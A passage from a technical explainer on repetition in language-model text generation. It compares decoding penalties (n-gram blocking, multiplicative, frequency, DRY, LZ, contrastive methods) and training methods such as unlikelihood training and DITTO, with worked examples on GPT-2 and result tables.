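**N-gram blocking** forbids any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. With n = 4, no repeated phrase can run longer than three tokens. In the example, this removes "home", because the text already contains "the dog ran home". Rescaling the remaining probabilities gives "away" 0.73 and "the" 0.27.

The block also prevents repetition that the text needs. A four-token name can appear only once, and a table can't reuse a four-token label. The model can still repeat itself with small changes, as it did in the German drama scenes. A larger n allows longer names to recur but lets through more of each repeated phrase.

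### The multiplicative penalty

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced a softer method for their own 1.63-billion-parameter model. They wanted truthful answers. When a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a good model ranks Canberra first but gives some probability to Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling sometimes picks a wrong answer. Greedy decoding avoids that error but tends to loop. They therefore kept a nearly greedy choice and divided the logit of every token already generated by a number θ:

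new logit = logit ÷ θ

They found that θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance between truthfulness and avoiding repetition, provided the model's probabilities were reliable. In the dog example, θ = 1.2 lowers the score of "home" from 3 to 2.5 and its probability from 0.67 to 0.56. It also lowers the score of "the", because the penalty depends only on whether a token has already appeared.

Division fails for negative logits because it makes the token more probable. For example, dividing −3 by 1.2 gives −2.5. After a user reported this in 2019, Hugging Face changed its library to divide positive logits and multiply negative ones, and most programs for running language models now do the same.

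### Why adding a constant changes the penalty

Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, shows that this fix has a problem of its own. Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax then multiplies every exponential by the same factor, e^c, which cancels out. Training therefore does not determine where zero lies on the logit scale. But the penalty depends on each logit's distance from zero, as the dog example shows with θ = 1.2:

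| Constant added to every logit | "home" before → after the penalty | Reduction | Probability of "home" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −7 → −8.4 | 1.4 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 3 → 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| +10 | 13 → 10.8 | 2.2 | 0.23 |

Without the penalty, "home" has a probability of 0.67 in every row.

Hollows ran each model twice with greedy decoding and θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs differed at 58% of positions for GPT-2 Small and 96% for GPT-2 Large. With no penalty, or with one that subtracts a fixed amount, they never differed. The percentages overstate how often the constant directly changes a choice, because one early change alters the text that follows.

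Logits also differ greatly between sizes of GPT-2. The typical top logit was about −161 in GPT-2 Small and 13 in GPT-2 Large. At θ = 1.2, a repeated token with a logit of −161 loses 32 points, which divides its odds by roughly 10^14. A repeated token with a logit of 13.3 loses 2.2 points, which divides its odds by about 9. The same setting can therefore almost forbid repeats in GPT-2 Small but only discourage them in GPT-2 Large.

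High penalties damage text that depends on repeated symbols. Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a newer model for writing code, for JSON data. Its outputs were valid 97% of the time without a penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. A repeated closing bracket with a logit of 20 loses 4.6 points at θ = 1.3, so greedy decoding replaces it if an unused token is less than 4.6 points behind. In tests by Lazaridis and colleagues, a small Gemma 4 model at θ = 1.3 replaced the correct command "writeln!" in a program with an invented one, "writable!". Its code was unaffected at 1.15.

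One remedy is to apply the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities, which don't change when a constant is added to the logits. This raises each repeated token's probability to the power θ before rescaling. Hugging Face's library works this way for beam search, but not for greedy decoding or sampling. But the method barely lowers a probability that is close to 1, since 0.99^1.3 is 0.987. On GPT-2 Small, Hollows could match the ordinary penalty's effect at θ = 1.02, but not at 1.05 or above, even with powers as high as 10.

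### The multiplicative penalty on GPT-2 XL

Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, tested the repetition penalty by having GPT-2 XL continue 1,000 web-page openings for up to 128 tokens. Their version penalises only tokens that appeared in a recent window. One of their main tests used θ = 1.5 and a window of 100 tokens. Their version also discourages the model from ending early, because strong penalties tended to make the text too short.

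| Decoding | Diversity | MAUVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 20.1% | 0.270 |
| Greedy, penalty on all earlier tokens | 99.5% | 0.813 |
| Greedy, penalty on recent tokens | 98.7% | 0.954 |
| Top-p sampling | 91.8% | 0.945 |
| Contrastive search | 91.3% | 0.925 |

Diversity is the product of the shares of n-grams that are not repeated, as in Su and Xu's comparison of prompts. Both penalties removed nearly all repetition, but the version that counted every earlier token scored much lower on MAUVE. The shorter window's advantage is uncertain because the version in the table also produced longer texts. On a separate set of prompts, removing the length adjustment alone lowered MAUVE from 0.961 to 0.928.

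Two English specialists compared 50 continuations per method and preferred the recent-token penalty to top-p sampling in 76% of cases. When Zhu and colleagues used a language model as the judge on 200 samples, the figure was only 55%. The penalty is clearly better than plain greedy decoding in these tests, but its advantage over top-p is less certain.

### Presence and frequency penalties

A **presence penalty** subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has appeared. A **frequency penalty** subtracts an amount for each appearance:

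new logit = logit − α × (number of earlier appearances)

Adding a constant to every logit does not change the effect of either penalty. Both penalties are typically set between about 0.1 and 1.5. In the dog example, a presence penalty of 0.5 lowers the logits of "home" and "the" by 0.5 each. A frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers "home" by 0.5 but "the" by 1, because "the" has appeared twice. The frequency penalty therefore lowers the harmless word more than the word that would continue the loop.

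This gets worse in a long text. If "the" has appeared 25 times, a frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 12.5 from its logit. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) saw the result in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. With a frequency penalty of 0.3 and greedy decoding, the model repeated one token until its penalty grew too large, then switched to repeating another.

### DRY

**DRY**, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend a match with earlier text. At each step, the program looks for the longest span at the end of the text that also appeared earlier, followed by the candidate token. If that span has n tokens and n is at least L, the penalty is

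λ × β^(n − L)

The usual settings are λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2. In the dog example, the last three tokens, "the dog ran", appeared earlier, followed by "home". The penalty on "home" is 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4, and "the" receives none.

| Method | home | away | the |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4-gram blocking | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Multiplicative, θ = 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
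| Presence, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Frequency, 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| DRY | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

With greedy decoding, only 4-gram blocking and DRY change the chosen token in this example. The DRY penalty grows with the length of the match, from 0.8 for two tokens to 4.3 for five and 70 for ten.

DRY, like the suffix-extension rate, stops matching at layout tokens, which it calls sequence breakers. By default, these are tokens containing a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. DRY never penalises the breakers.

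### The LZ penalty

Compression programs such as gzip save space by replacing a repeated passage with a reference to its earlier copy. The **LZ penalty** uses the same idea to find text that is easy to predict from earlier copies. It compares the last 32 tokens with the 512 before them and estimates how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text. It then adds 0.15 times that number to the token's logit, so new material gets the largest increase:

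| Candidate token | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Absent from the 512 tokens | log₂(vocabulary size) |
| Present, but doesn't extend a match | log₂(distance back) |
| Extends a match of l tokens at distance d | log₂(1 + (d − l − 1) ÷ (l × d)) − 1 |

With GPT-2's vocabulary, a new token gains 2.3 points, and a token last used 100 positions back gains 1.0. A token that would extend a ten-token match at distance 50 loses 0.1. The method therefore penalises loops most, but it also favours new words over ordinary recent ones.

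Ginart and colleagues tested the penalty on two reasoning models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using difficult science and mathematics questions. It removed almost all loops, even with greedy decoding, and did not lower the models' scores. The multiplicative penalty, even at its best settings, still left loops in up to about 4% of responses at low temperatures. The tests did not include GPT-2.

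### How well DRY works

Weidmann and colleagues published a controlled test of DRY in August 2026. Their main comparison used three chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and nine kinds of prompt. They tuned all methods on a separate set of prompts. The table gives the average suffix-extension rate for spans of at least four tokens, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the larger Llama-3-70B.

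| Method | Suffix-extension rate | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.124 | 92.1% |
| Placebo | 0.121 | not given |
| Presence penalty, 0.5 | 0.112 | not given |
| Frequency penalty, 0.5 | 0.097 | not given |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.083 | 88.4% |
| DRY | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| N-gram blocking | 0.043 | 81.2% |

The placebo changed scores as often as DRY but chose the tokens at random. It had almost no effect, so DRY's benefit comes from which tokens it penalises. DRY also cut the rate from 0.088 to 0.042 on Llama-3-70B and from 0.076 to 0.039 on a 120-billion-parameter model.

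Blocking produced the lowest rate but greatly lowered accuracy. The paper lists the blocking setting as n = 4, which should have reduced the rate to zero, because extending a matched four-token span always repeats a 4-gram. The reported 0.043 may therefore come from a longer n or from a difference in how the program counted tokens.

The suffix-extension rate measures the event that DRY penalises, so a fall in it is partly expected. A human study of 600 pairs of texts from the 7-billion-parameter model, with three raters for each pair, provides more independent evidence. For avoiding loops, raters preferred DRY in 48% of comparisons with no penalty and preferred no penalty in 7%, with the rest tied. They saw no clear difference in fluency or formatting. In comparisons with a multiplicative penalty of 1.15, they preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of cases and the multiplicative penalty's in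 8%. Some commented that the multiplicative penalty had broken bulleted lists or changed speakers' names.

The multiplicative penalty did better than DRY on one measure. Texts generated with it ran for an average of 137 tokens without a loop, compared with 107 for DRY and 100 with no penalty.

### Bounded and growing penalties

The main test of DRY used texts of at most 256 tokens and plain sampling, which always leaves some chance of leaving a loop. Chen and Wang studied penalties combined with top-p sampling, which can make a loop inescapable by removing every token except the one that continues it.

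If a penalty can never exceed some amount D, it only raises the probability at which a lock forms. Under top-p with p = 0.9, a loop token stays locked if

log(q ÷ (1 − q)) ≥ log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + D

where q is its probability before the penalty. The threshold is 0.9 without a penalty, 0.961 with D = 1 and 0.9945 with D = 3. Repetition can push the probabilities in a loop above all of these.

Chen and Wang added penalties to top-p sampling in their test of repeated spans. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of spans locked, and a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 on the last 64 tokens left 31% to 99% locked. In the eleventh, Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 19% and 7%.

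A frequency penalty that counts the whole text has no such ceiling, and it left no spans locked at the end of the test. Suppose a loop token is e^10 times (about 22,000 times) as probable as all unused tokens together, and it appears once in each copy. With a frequency penalty of 0.5, the lock must open after about 16 copies:

(10 − log(0.9 ÷ 0.1)) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 15.6

The drawback of a frequency penalty is that it also grows each time an ordinary word is repeated. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote lists and tables, even a frequency penalty of 0.1 lowered the average share of requested items it produced from 66% to 43%.

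The LZ penalty is also bounded. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it can lower a loop token's logit by at most about 2.5 relative to a new token's. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, a loop token with a probability above roughly 0.991 would therefore still be the only one available to sample. The penalty's good results on reasoning models suggest that it usually stops a loop before probabilities get that high.

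### The loops DRY misses

DRY's penalty grows without a fixed limit only if the loop contains no sequence breakers. Because a match can't cross a breaker, the longest run of tokens between breakers sets a ceiling. If that run has g tokens, the largest possible penalty under the usual settings is

0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3)

The DRY penalty is 4.3 for a run of six tokens and 13.1 for a run of eight. Chen and Wang tested the effect by inserting colons into ordinary sentences at regular intervals. Of the spans that top-p had locked, 61% stayed locked under DRY with a colon after every six tokens, but only 0.2% with one after every eight. When they inserted semicolons, which unlike colons are not breakers, DRY unlocked every span. The weakness therefore affects short lines, JSON records and quoted dialogue, but not punctuated text in general.

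Removing the breakers would close the gap but damage the layout. When Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY on tables and scripted dialogue, it wrongly penalised a necessary token at 1.2% of steps with breakers and 28.4% without them.

Chen and Wang instead add a **count term**, which depends on how many times the same continuation has occurred. They count the earlier places where the same 24 tokens led to the same next token. If there are c such places and c is at least 2, the penalty is

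0.8 × 3^(c − 2)

The count term rises from 0.8 at two occurrences to 7.2 at four and 65 at six. It ignores breakers, so it grows in every loop that repeats often enough within the 4,096 tokens it searches. The combined method applies the larger of the count term and the DRY penalty. The table shows combined results for 1,800 structured outputs from five models, with each output limited to 3,000 tokens.

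| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term alone | 92 | 1 |

### Whether DRY harms reasoning

Weidmann and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with DRY, but Chen and Wang found a clear one:

| Model and test | Developers' settings | With DRY | Change in points |
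| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | −14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −11.4 |

Solutions to MATH-500 problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K, often copy an expression from one line to the next, and DRY starts to penalise this copying at the third token. On one problem, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. On many of the other problems it lost, Qwen ran out of tokens.

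The two studies tested different conditions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Weidmann and colleagues measured mathematics only with GSM8K on a 70-billion-parameter model, which the penalty may have affected less. They also searched only the last 1,024 tokens for matches, while Chen and Wang searched the last 4,096. When Chen and Wang reduced their search to 1,024, Qwen recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but remained 9.2 below its original score, and Llama barely changed. Neither study tested a large model on the harder problems, so DRY's effect in that case is unknown.

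When Chen and Wang used the count term alone, accuracy stayed within about 1 point of its level under the developers' settings. Adding the count term to DRY did not recover the accuracy lost with DRY, so the loss comes from DRY's penalty on short matches.

DRY also interferes with requests for exact copies. On 12 tasks that asked for repeated text, it reduced the share of successful outputs from above 90% to about 10%. Weidmann and colleagues also included copying tasks, but their main reported result on those tasks is a lower suffix-extension rate. Correct copying raises that rate, so the drop could be partly due to failed copies.

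### Contrastive search

The penalties so far compare tokens. **Contrastive search** compares the model's internal representations of them, so it can also discourage a token that merely resembles earlier text. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, score each of the k most probable tokens by

(1 − α) × probability − α × highest similarity to any earlier token

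and choose the highest score. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two hidden states, which is 1 when they point the same way. Common settings are k between 3 and 10 and α = 0.6. The method involves no chance, but the model has to process every candidate to obtain its hidden state.

In the dog example, suppose the highest similarity is 0.98 for "home" and 0.50 for "away". The scores are −0.32 and −0.20, so contrastive search chooses "away". But if "away" has a similarity of 0.95, its score falls to −0.47 and contrastive search chooses "home". The method fails if the model's hidden states are all alike. Su and colleagues found similarities above 0.95 between different tokens in the same sentence in GPT-2 Small.

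They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia in the ordinary way and with an added objective that pushes hidden states apart.

| Training and decoding | Repeated 4-grams | MAUVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, greedy | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Ordinary, contrastive search | 32.4% | 0.18 |
| Ordinary, top-p (p = 0.95) | 0.4% | 0.90 |
| Contrastive, greedy | 60.2% | 0.05 |
| Contrastive, contrastive search | 0.3% | 0.94 |
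| Human text | 0.3% | 1.00 |

The new training and the new search worked well only in combination. Human raters scored the combination higher than top-p sampling for coherence and fluency, but gave both 3.96 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.21 for human text.

GPT-2 Large doesn't need contrastive training to work with contrastive search. Su and Collier (2022), in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, found that the model's hidden states are already spread out. Raters preferred its text without contrastive training in 28.2% of comparisons and with it in 26.9%, and judged the rest equal. Contrastive search also worked well on the unmodified GPT-2 XL in tests by Zhu and colleagues. GPT-2 Large and XL are therefore the safe choices for contrastive search, while GPT-2 Small needs retraining first.

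### Contrastive decoding

**Contrastive decoding** compares two models rather than two parts of the text. It favours tokens to which a stronger model gives much more probability than a weaker one:

score = log(probability in the stronger model) − log(probability in the weaker model)

Contrastive decoding is based on the idea that a weaker model has the same faults as a stronger one, but to a greater degree. It scores each token by the natural log of its probability in the stronger model divided by its probability in the weaker one. Suppose GPT-2 XL gives "home" a probability of 0.6 and "away" 0.2, while GPT-2 Small gives them 0.8 and 0.05. "Home" then scores −0.29 and "away" scores 1.39, so "away" is preferred. To keep out nonsense, the method considers only tokens that pass a min-p cutoff, meaning their probability in the stronger model is at least a set fraction, often 0.1, of the most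 likely token's.

Su and Xu compared contrastive decoding and contrastive search on GPT-2 XL. Contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE, but contrastive search produced more varied and coherent text, and human raters preferred it for news, Wikipedia articles and stories.

On newer models, Weidmann and colleagues found that contrastive decoding raised the suffix-extension rate from 0.124 to 0.145. One of the three models had no smaller version, so they used it as both the stronger and the weaker model, but excluding it hardly changed the rate for contrastive decoding. The increase may come from the method's probability cutoff, which, like the one in min-p sampling, can exclude every token except the one that continues a loop, whatever the weaker model predicts.

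### Choosing and tuning a penalty for GPT-2

GPT-2 Large loops in fewer than 1% of outputs with ordinary prompts and top-p sampling at p = 0.95, so a repetition penalty has few loops to prevent. A penalty is more useful with greedy decoding, a low temperature or a prompt that already contains repeated text.

Under greedy decoding, the penalty must exceed the difference in logits between the loop token and the best alternative. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.02, that difference is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.02), or about 3.8. A presence penalty of 0.5 would change nothing, while a penalty of 4 would break the loop at that step if the alternative had not already appeared in the text. But a penalty that large would also suppress many necessary words, so a method that targets repeated phrases is better when the loop tokens have high probability.

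DRY is a reasonable first choice for prose, although none of the tests above used it on GPT-2. With L = 2, it can make GPT-2 misspell a long name the second time it appears, since rare names take many tokens. Raising L allows longer exact matches. For lists or records with short lines, the count term penalises the loops that DRY misses.

Hugging Face's text generator offers the multiplicative penalty but no presence or frequency penalty. It also penalises tokens from the prompt, which can discourage the names a story is supposed to use. Judging by the logits that Hollows measured, a reasonable starting value is about θ = 1.02 for GPT-2 Small and between 1.1 and 1.2 for GPT-2 Large. For GPT-2 XL, a tested starting point is the θ = 1.5 that Zhu and colleagues applied to the last 100 tokens. A value that works for one size should be retested before it is used for another.

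The program should apply the penalty before top-p or top-k removes tokens. If top-p has already removed every token except the one that continues the loop, lowering that token's score has no effect.

One can tune the penalty by raising its strength in small steps on a set of trial prompts until repetition falls to the level of human text of the same kind. Going further removes repeats that readers expect. The trial prompts should include some that need repetition, such as a story with a long name or a list with fixed labels. A person should read the results, because the repetition score falls when the model misspells a name as well as when it stops looping.

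## Training the tendency out

A penalty or sampling rule has to act on every token GPT-2 writes, because the weights still make repeats likely. Several research groups have tried to change the weights so that neither is needed. Most of their methods keep likelihood training and add either a training penalty for repeats or a limit on copying. All of them reduce repetition under greedy decoding, but by very different amounts, and only some of the experiments used the released GPT-2.

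### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues proposed *unlikelihood training*, which lowers the probability of unwanted tokens while likelihood training raises the probability of the correct one. In the token-level version, the loss at each position is

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over every earlier token c in the passage except the correct next token, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

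Suppose the text so far is "the dog ran home and the", the real next word is "cat", and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" 0.2. With α = 1, natural logarithms and negligible probabilities for the other earlier words, the likelihood term is 1.61 and the penalty is 0.69. The penalty would be 2.30 if "dog" had a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 if "dog" had a probability of 0.01, so it mainly affects repeated words to which the model gives a high probability.

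Likelihood training lowers the score of every token except the correct one, but adding the penalty can raise the scores of incorrect tokens too. With α = 1 and one penalised token, an update raises the scores of all the other tokens whenever the penalised one has more than half the probability.

The token-level version uses only human text as context, so it never scores a loop the model has generated. The sequence-level version scores the model's own output. The model receives the first 50 tokens of a passage and generates 100 more by greedy decoding. Each token in this continuation that belongs to a repeated n-gram adds −log(1 − p) to the loss. Half of the updates use this loss and half use the original one, to preserve the model's ability to predict human text. This stage takes 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the main training.

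The table shows results for the 16-layer Transformer that Welleck and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training | Seq-rep-4, greedy | Seq-rep-4, beam search | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood only | 0.442 | 0.523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level | 0.283 | 0.336 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level | 0.137 | 0.019 | 25.42 |
| Both levels | 0.058 | 0.013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | 0.006 | not applicable |

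Sequence-level training accounted for most of the reduction in repetition. It also made beam search less repetitive than greedy decoding, although beam search is usually the more repetitive of the two in this model. With both levels of training, beam search continuations contained about 19,100 different tokens, up from 9,500 and close to the 19,800 in human text.

People then compared pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. The table shows how often they chose the continuation from the model trained at both levels and decoded with beam search, with wins and losses in brackets.

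| Compared with | Crowdworkers | Language researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, beam search | 82% (41–9) | not tested |
| Ordinary model, top-p (p = 0.9) | 59% (47–33) | 83% (30–6) |
| Ordinary model, beam search with 4-gram blocking | 60% (50–34) | 74% (25–9) |
| Human text | 36% (26–46) | not tested |

The improvement over plain beam search is clear. The claim that the method beats top-p sampling rests mainly on 36 judgements by researchers, because the crowdworkers' preference was not statistically significant. The crowdworkers had to pass two checks by choosing a human continuation over one the ordinary model produced by greedy decoding, so those who passed may have been more alert to repetition than most readers.

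#### The test on GPT-2 Medium

An appendix to the paper describes sequence-level training of the released GPT-2 Medium, using 10,000 smaller updates on one graphics processor. It also includes a copy with ordinary fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia text, making this one of the few direct comparisons between base GPT-2 and its fine-tuned copies. "Wrong repeats" are the positions in human text where the model's top prediction is a recently used token but not the correct one.

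| Model | Seq-rep-4, greedy | Perplexity | Wrong repeats | Different tokens predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base GPT-2 Medium | 0.506 | 20.75 | 30.6% | 13,300 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.460 | 15.82 | 30.5% | 11,800 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 0.042 | 18.49 | 31.7% | 11,300 |
| Human text | 0.005 | not applicable | not applicable | 17,700 |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely reduced repetition, while sequence-level training removed more than 90% of it. Welleck and colleagues say that sequence-level training preserved the language model's quality. This is true compared with base GPT-2, which had seen no Wikipedia pages, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same text achieved better perplexity.

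After training, the model predicted recently used tokens on human text as often as before, and its predictions drew on a slightly smaller vocabulary (last two columns). It had learned to avoid repeating whole phrases, but its top choice for the next token was no less common than before.

### DITTO

Xu and colleagues designed DITTO to remove self-reinforcement directly. They take a sentence from the training text and repeat it until it fills the model's input, which is 1,536 tokens long. The model then learns to make each copy less likely than the one before. For each token in a copy, the loss is

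loss = −log(1 − |p(this copy) − λ × p(previous copy)|)

The loss is lowest when the token's probability is λ times its probability in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, a token's probability should fall from 0.8 in one copy to 0.4 in the next and to 0.025 after four more. Training treats the previous copy's probability as fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by making the earlier copy more likely.

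The researchers fine-tuned their 750-million-parameter Transformer for 10,000 steps, half on repeated sentences and half on ordinary text. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated 4-grams fell from 44.2% to 22.0%, still above the 1.1% found in human text. The share of repeated sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%.

Unlikelihood training at both levels left only 7.6% of 4-grams repeated, but its texts were less like human writing than DITTO's, with a MAUVE score of 0.48 compared with 0.77. Xu and colleagues report that its texts often had little to do with the prompt.

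DITTO also improved perplexity on human text from 25.68 to 24.33. Some of that gain could come from the additional ordinary training mixed into the 10,000 steps.

Human raters judged grammar, relevance, coherence and informativeness in a study with 100 prompts. The table shows how often they preferred DITTO to each alternative. ScaleGrad is a 2021 method by Lin and colleagues that shifts probability towards tokens not yet in the text.

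| Alternative | Greedy decoding | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 84% | 65% |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 80% | 71% |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 65% | 62% |
| ScaleGrad | 68% | 63% |

Xu and colleagues also repeated their original test, feeding each model many copies of a sentence. The probability of the sentence still rose with each copy after unlikelihood training or ScaleGrad, but fell rapidly after DITTO. This suggests that a model can loop less often but still tend to stay in a loop once it has begun.

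### Separating hidden states

Su, Lan and colleagues designed SimCTG, a contrastive training method, to accompany contrastive search. Its extra loss term pushes the hidden states of different tokens apart. In the earlier figures for GPT-2 Small, it barely reduced repetition under greedy decoding. The favourable human ratings are for the training combined with contrastive search, so they don't show that people prefer the training alone.

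### Self-contrastive training

A language model learns to repeat before it learns much else. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch. At first, at about 90% of positions, the model's top prediction was a token that had already appeared in the text. Predictions of new tokens became common only later.

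Their method uses a copy of the model saved early in fine-tuning to correct this habit. During the rest of the training, they add the early copy's logits to those of the model they are training:

combined logit = new model's logit + w × early copy's logit

The researchers set the weight w to 4 where the correct next token is new to the text and the early copy wrongly predicts a repeat, and to zero everywhere else.

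Suppose the early copy gives "dog", a repeat, a logit of 2 and "cat", the correct new word, a logit of 0. With w = 4, "dog" receives 8 extra points. The early copy stays fixed, so "cat" becomes more probable than "dog" only if the new model scores it more than 8 points higher.

Guan and Huang fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles, then gave it 50 tokens and had it continue by greedy decoding up to a total of 512. The second column of the table gives the share of tokens that had appeared in the previous 128.

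| Training | Recently used tokens | Distinct-4 | MAUVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 76.9% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| ScaleGrad | 66.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Self-contrastive | 62.5% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Human text | 46.3% | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Self-contrastive training gave the best result in each column, but the resulting texts were still far from human writing. On short stories, it raised distinct-4 from 0.11 to 0.32, compared with 0.90 for human stories. Guan and Huang acknowledge that the model could still loop.

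The paper uses GPT-2 XL to measure the perplexity of the generated texts, so its figures are not comparable with those above. On the Wikipedia task, perplexity rose from 2.55 to 6.47, while human text scored 18.31. Greedy output therefore became less predictable but was still much more predictable than human text. The study had no human raters. Guan and Huang argue that automatic measures are reliable for repetition, but those measures can't show whether readers would find the new text better.

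### Repetition dropout

*Repetition dropout*, the method Li and colleagues used, hides repeated word pairs from the model during training. When the program selects a pair, it hides every copy in the passage. It makes a new selection for each layer, so the model can't adapt to one pattern of gaps. The loss is still ordinary likelihood, and nothing is hidden after training.

Hiding some of the repeats during training removed most of the repetition from a model with GPT-2's smallest design, but worsened its perplexity. Hiding a larger share of the repeats strengthened both effects.

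Repetition dropout also worked on the released GPT-2 XL, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia for three epochs (passes through the data). Repeated 4-grams made up 45.8% of its greedy output after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.7% after fine-tuning with repetition dropout. In one sample about a retired footballer, the model with ordinary fine-tuning listed one year after another in which he was an announcer for the Buffalo Bills or the Buffalo Braves. The model with repetition dropout moved on to a new job, a championship game and a reporter's question.

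The paper reports no human ratings. Repetition almost disappeared from the smaller model's text, but its MAUVE score, which measures how closely generated texts as a whole resemble human writing, rose only from 0.50 to 0.52.

### The same methods in two studies

Two of the papers each tested several methods on a single model. Under greedy decoding, each method changed 4-gram repetition in the same direction in both papers, but by different amounts.

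| Training | Transformer, 750 million parameters | GPT-2's smallest design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 32.6% |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 7.6% | not tested |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 4.4% |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 28.3% |
| Repetition dropout | not tested | 2.1% |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The first column comes from Xu and colleagues and the second from Li and colleagues. DITTO and ScaleGrad were about equal in the first study, but in the second DITTO left more than six times as much repetition as ScaleGrad.

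One possible reason is that the second study used shorter training passages. They held at most 256 tokens, compared with 1,536 in the first study, so an artificial DITTO passage would contain far fewer copies of its sentence. The models also differed in size. Neither study tested these explanations.

Each team's own method also came out best on the measure the team emphasised. This is common when researchers know their own method better than the alternatives, so results that another team has reproduced deserve more weight. In those results, token-level unlikelihood training has a modest but consistent effect. ScaleGrad always helps, but by widely varying amounts.

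### Whether the training punishes needed repetition

Xu and colleagues object that token-level unlikelihood training discourages repeats whether or not they are appropriate. The correct next word is often one the text has already used.

The token-level loss partly protects legitimate repetition because it never penalises the correct token. When an article about a lobster uses the lobster's name again, the loss doesn't penalise the name at that position. But the name is the wrong choice at most other positions, and training lowers its probability there. The sequence-level loss has no correct token to exempt because the model wrote the text, so it penalises a repeated full name in the same way as a loop.

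Sampling shows the effect most clearly, because the ordinary model repeats little under sampling in the first place. Xu and colleagues measured these shares of repeated 4-grams with top-p at p = 0.9:

| Training | Repeated 4-grams |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.40% |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 0.47% |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 0.08% |
| ScaleGrad | 0.40% |
| DITTO | 0.98% |
| Human text | 1.10% |

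Three of the methods produced much less repetition than people do. Welleck and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with 0.03% after sequence-level training and 0.6% in human text. Someone who plans to use top-p sampling would therefore gain little from unlikelihood training and may lose some natural repetition.

Xu and colleagues argue that DITTO avoids the problem because its training data contain both kinds of repetition. The model learns what to avoid from the artificial passages, and it learns useful repeats, such as names and set phrases, from the ordinary text. The improved perplexity and the near-human figure in the table support this. When the researchers also used DITTO to train BART, a model for summarising, a standard score for word overlap with human summaries rose slightly, from 44.11 to 44.41.

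Guan and Huang limit the damage by applying their correction only where the correct token is new. Li and colleagues accept that repetition dropout can harm perplexity, and they present it mainly as a way to test how much repetition in the training text matters.

These results don't cover tasks that call for exact repetition, such as writing a refrain or copying a line. DITTO would be worth testing on them, because it treats any immediately repeated sentence in its artificial passages as a fault.

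### Whether all the methods work for the same reason

Li and colleagues claim that penalising repeats in the training data is the underlying reason the methods all succeed. Their experiments with merged word pairs and with ScaleGrad partly supported this claim.

Guan and Huang provide further support from an experiment with a different purpose. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on three sets of 20,000 passages built from the same Wikipedia text, then counted the loops in text generated with greedy decoding.

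| Training passages | Outputs that looped |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary passages | 60.4% |
| 30 sentences chosen at random | 96.0% |
| 30 random sentences, with neighbours sharing almost no tokens | 1.7% |

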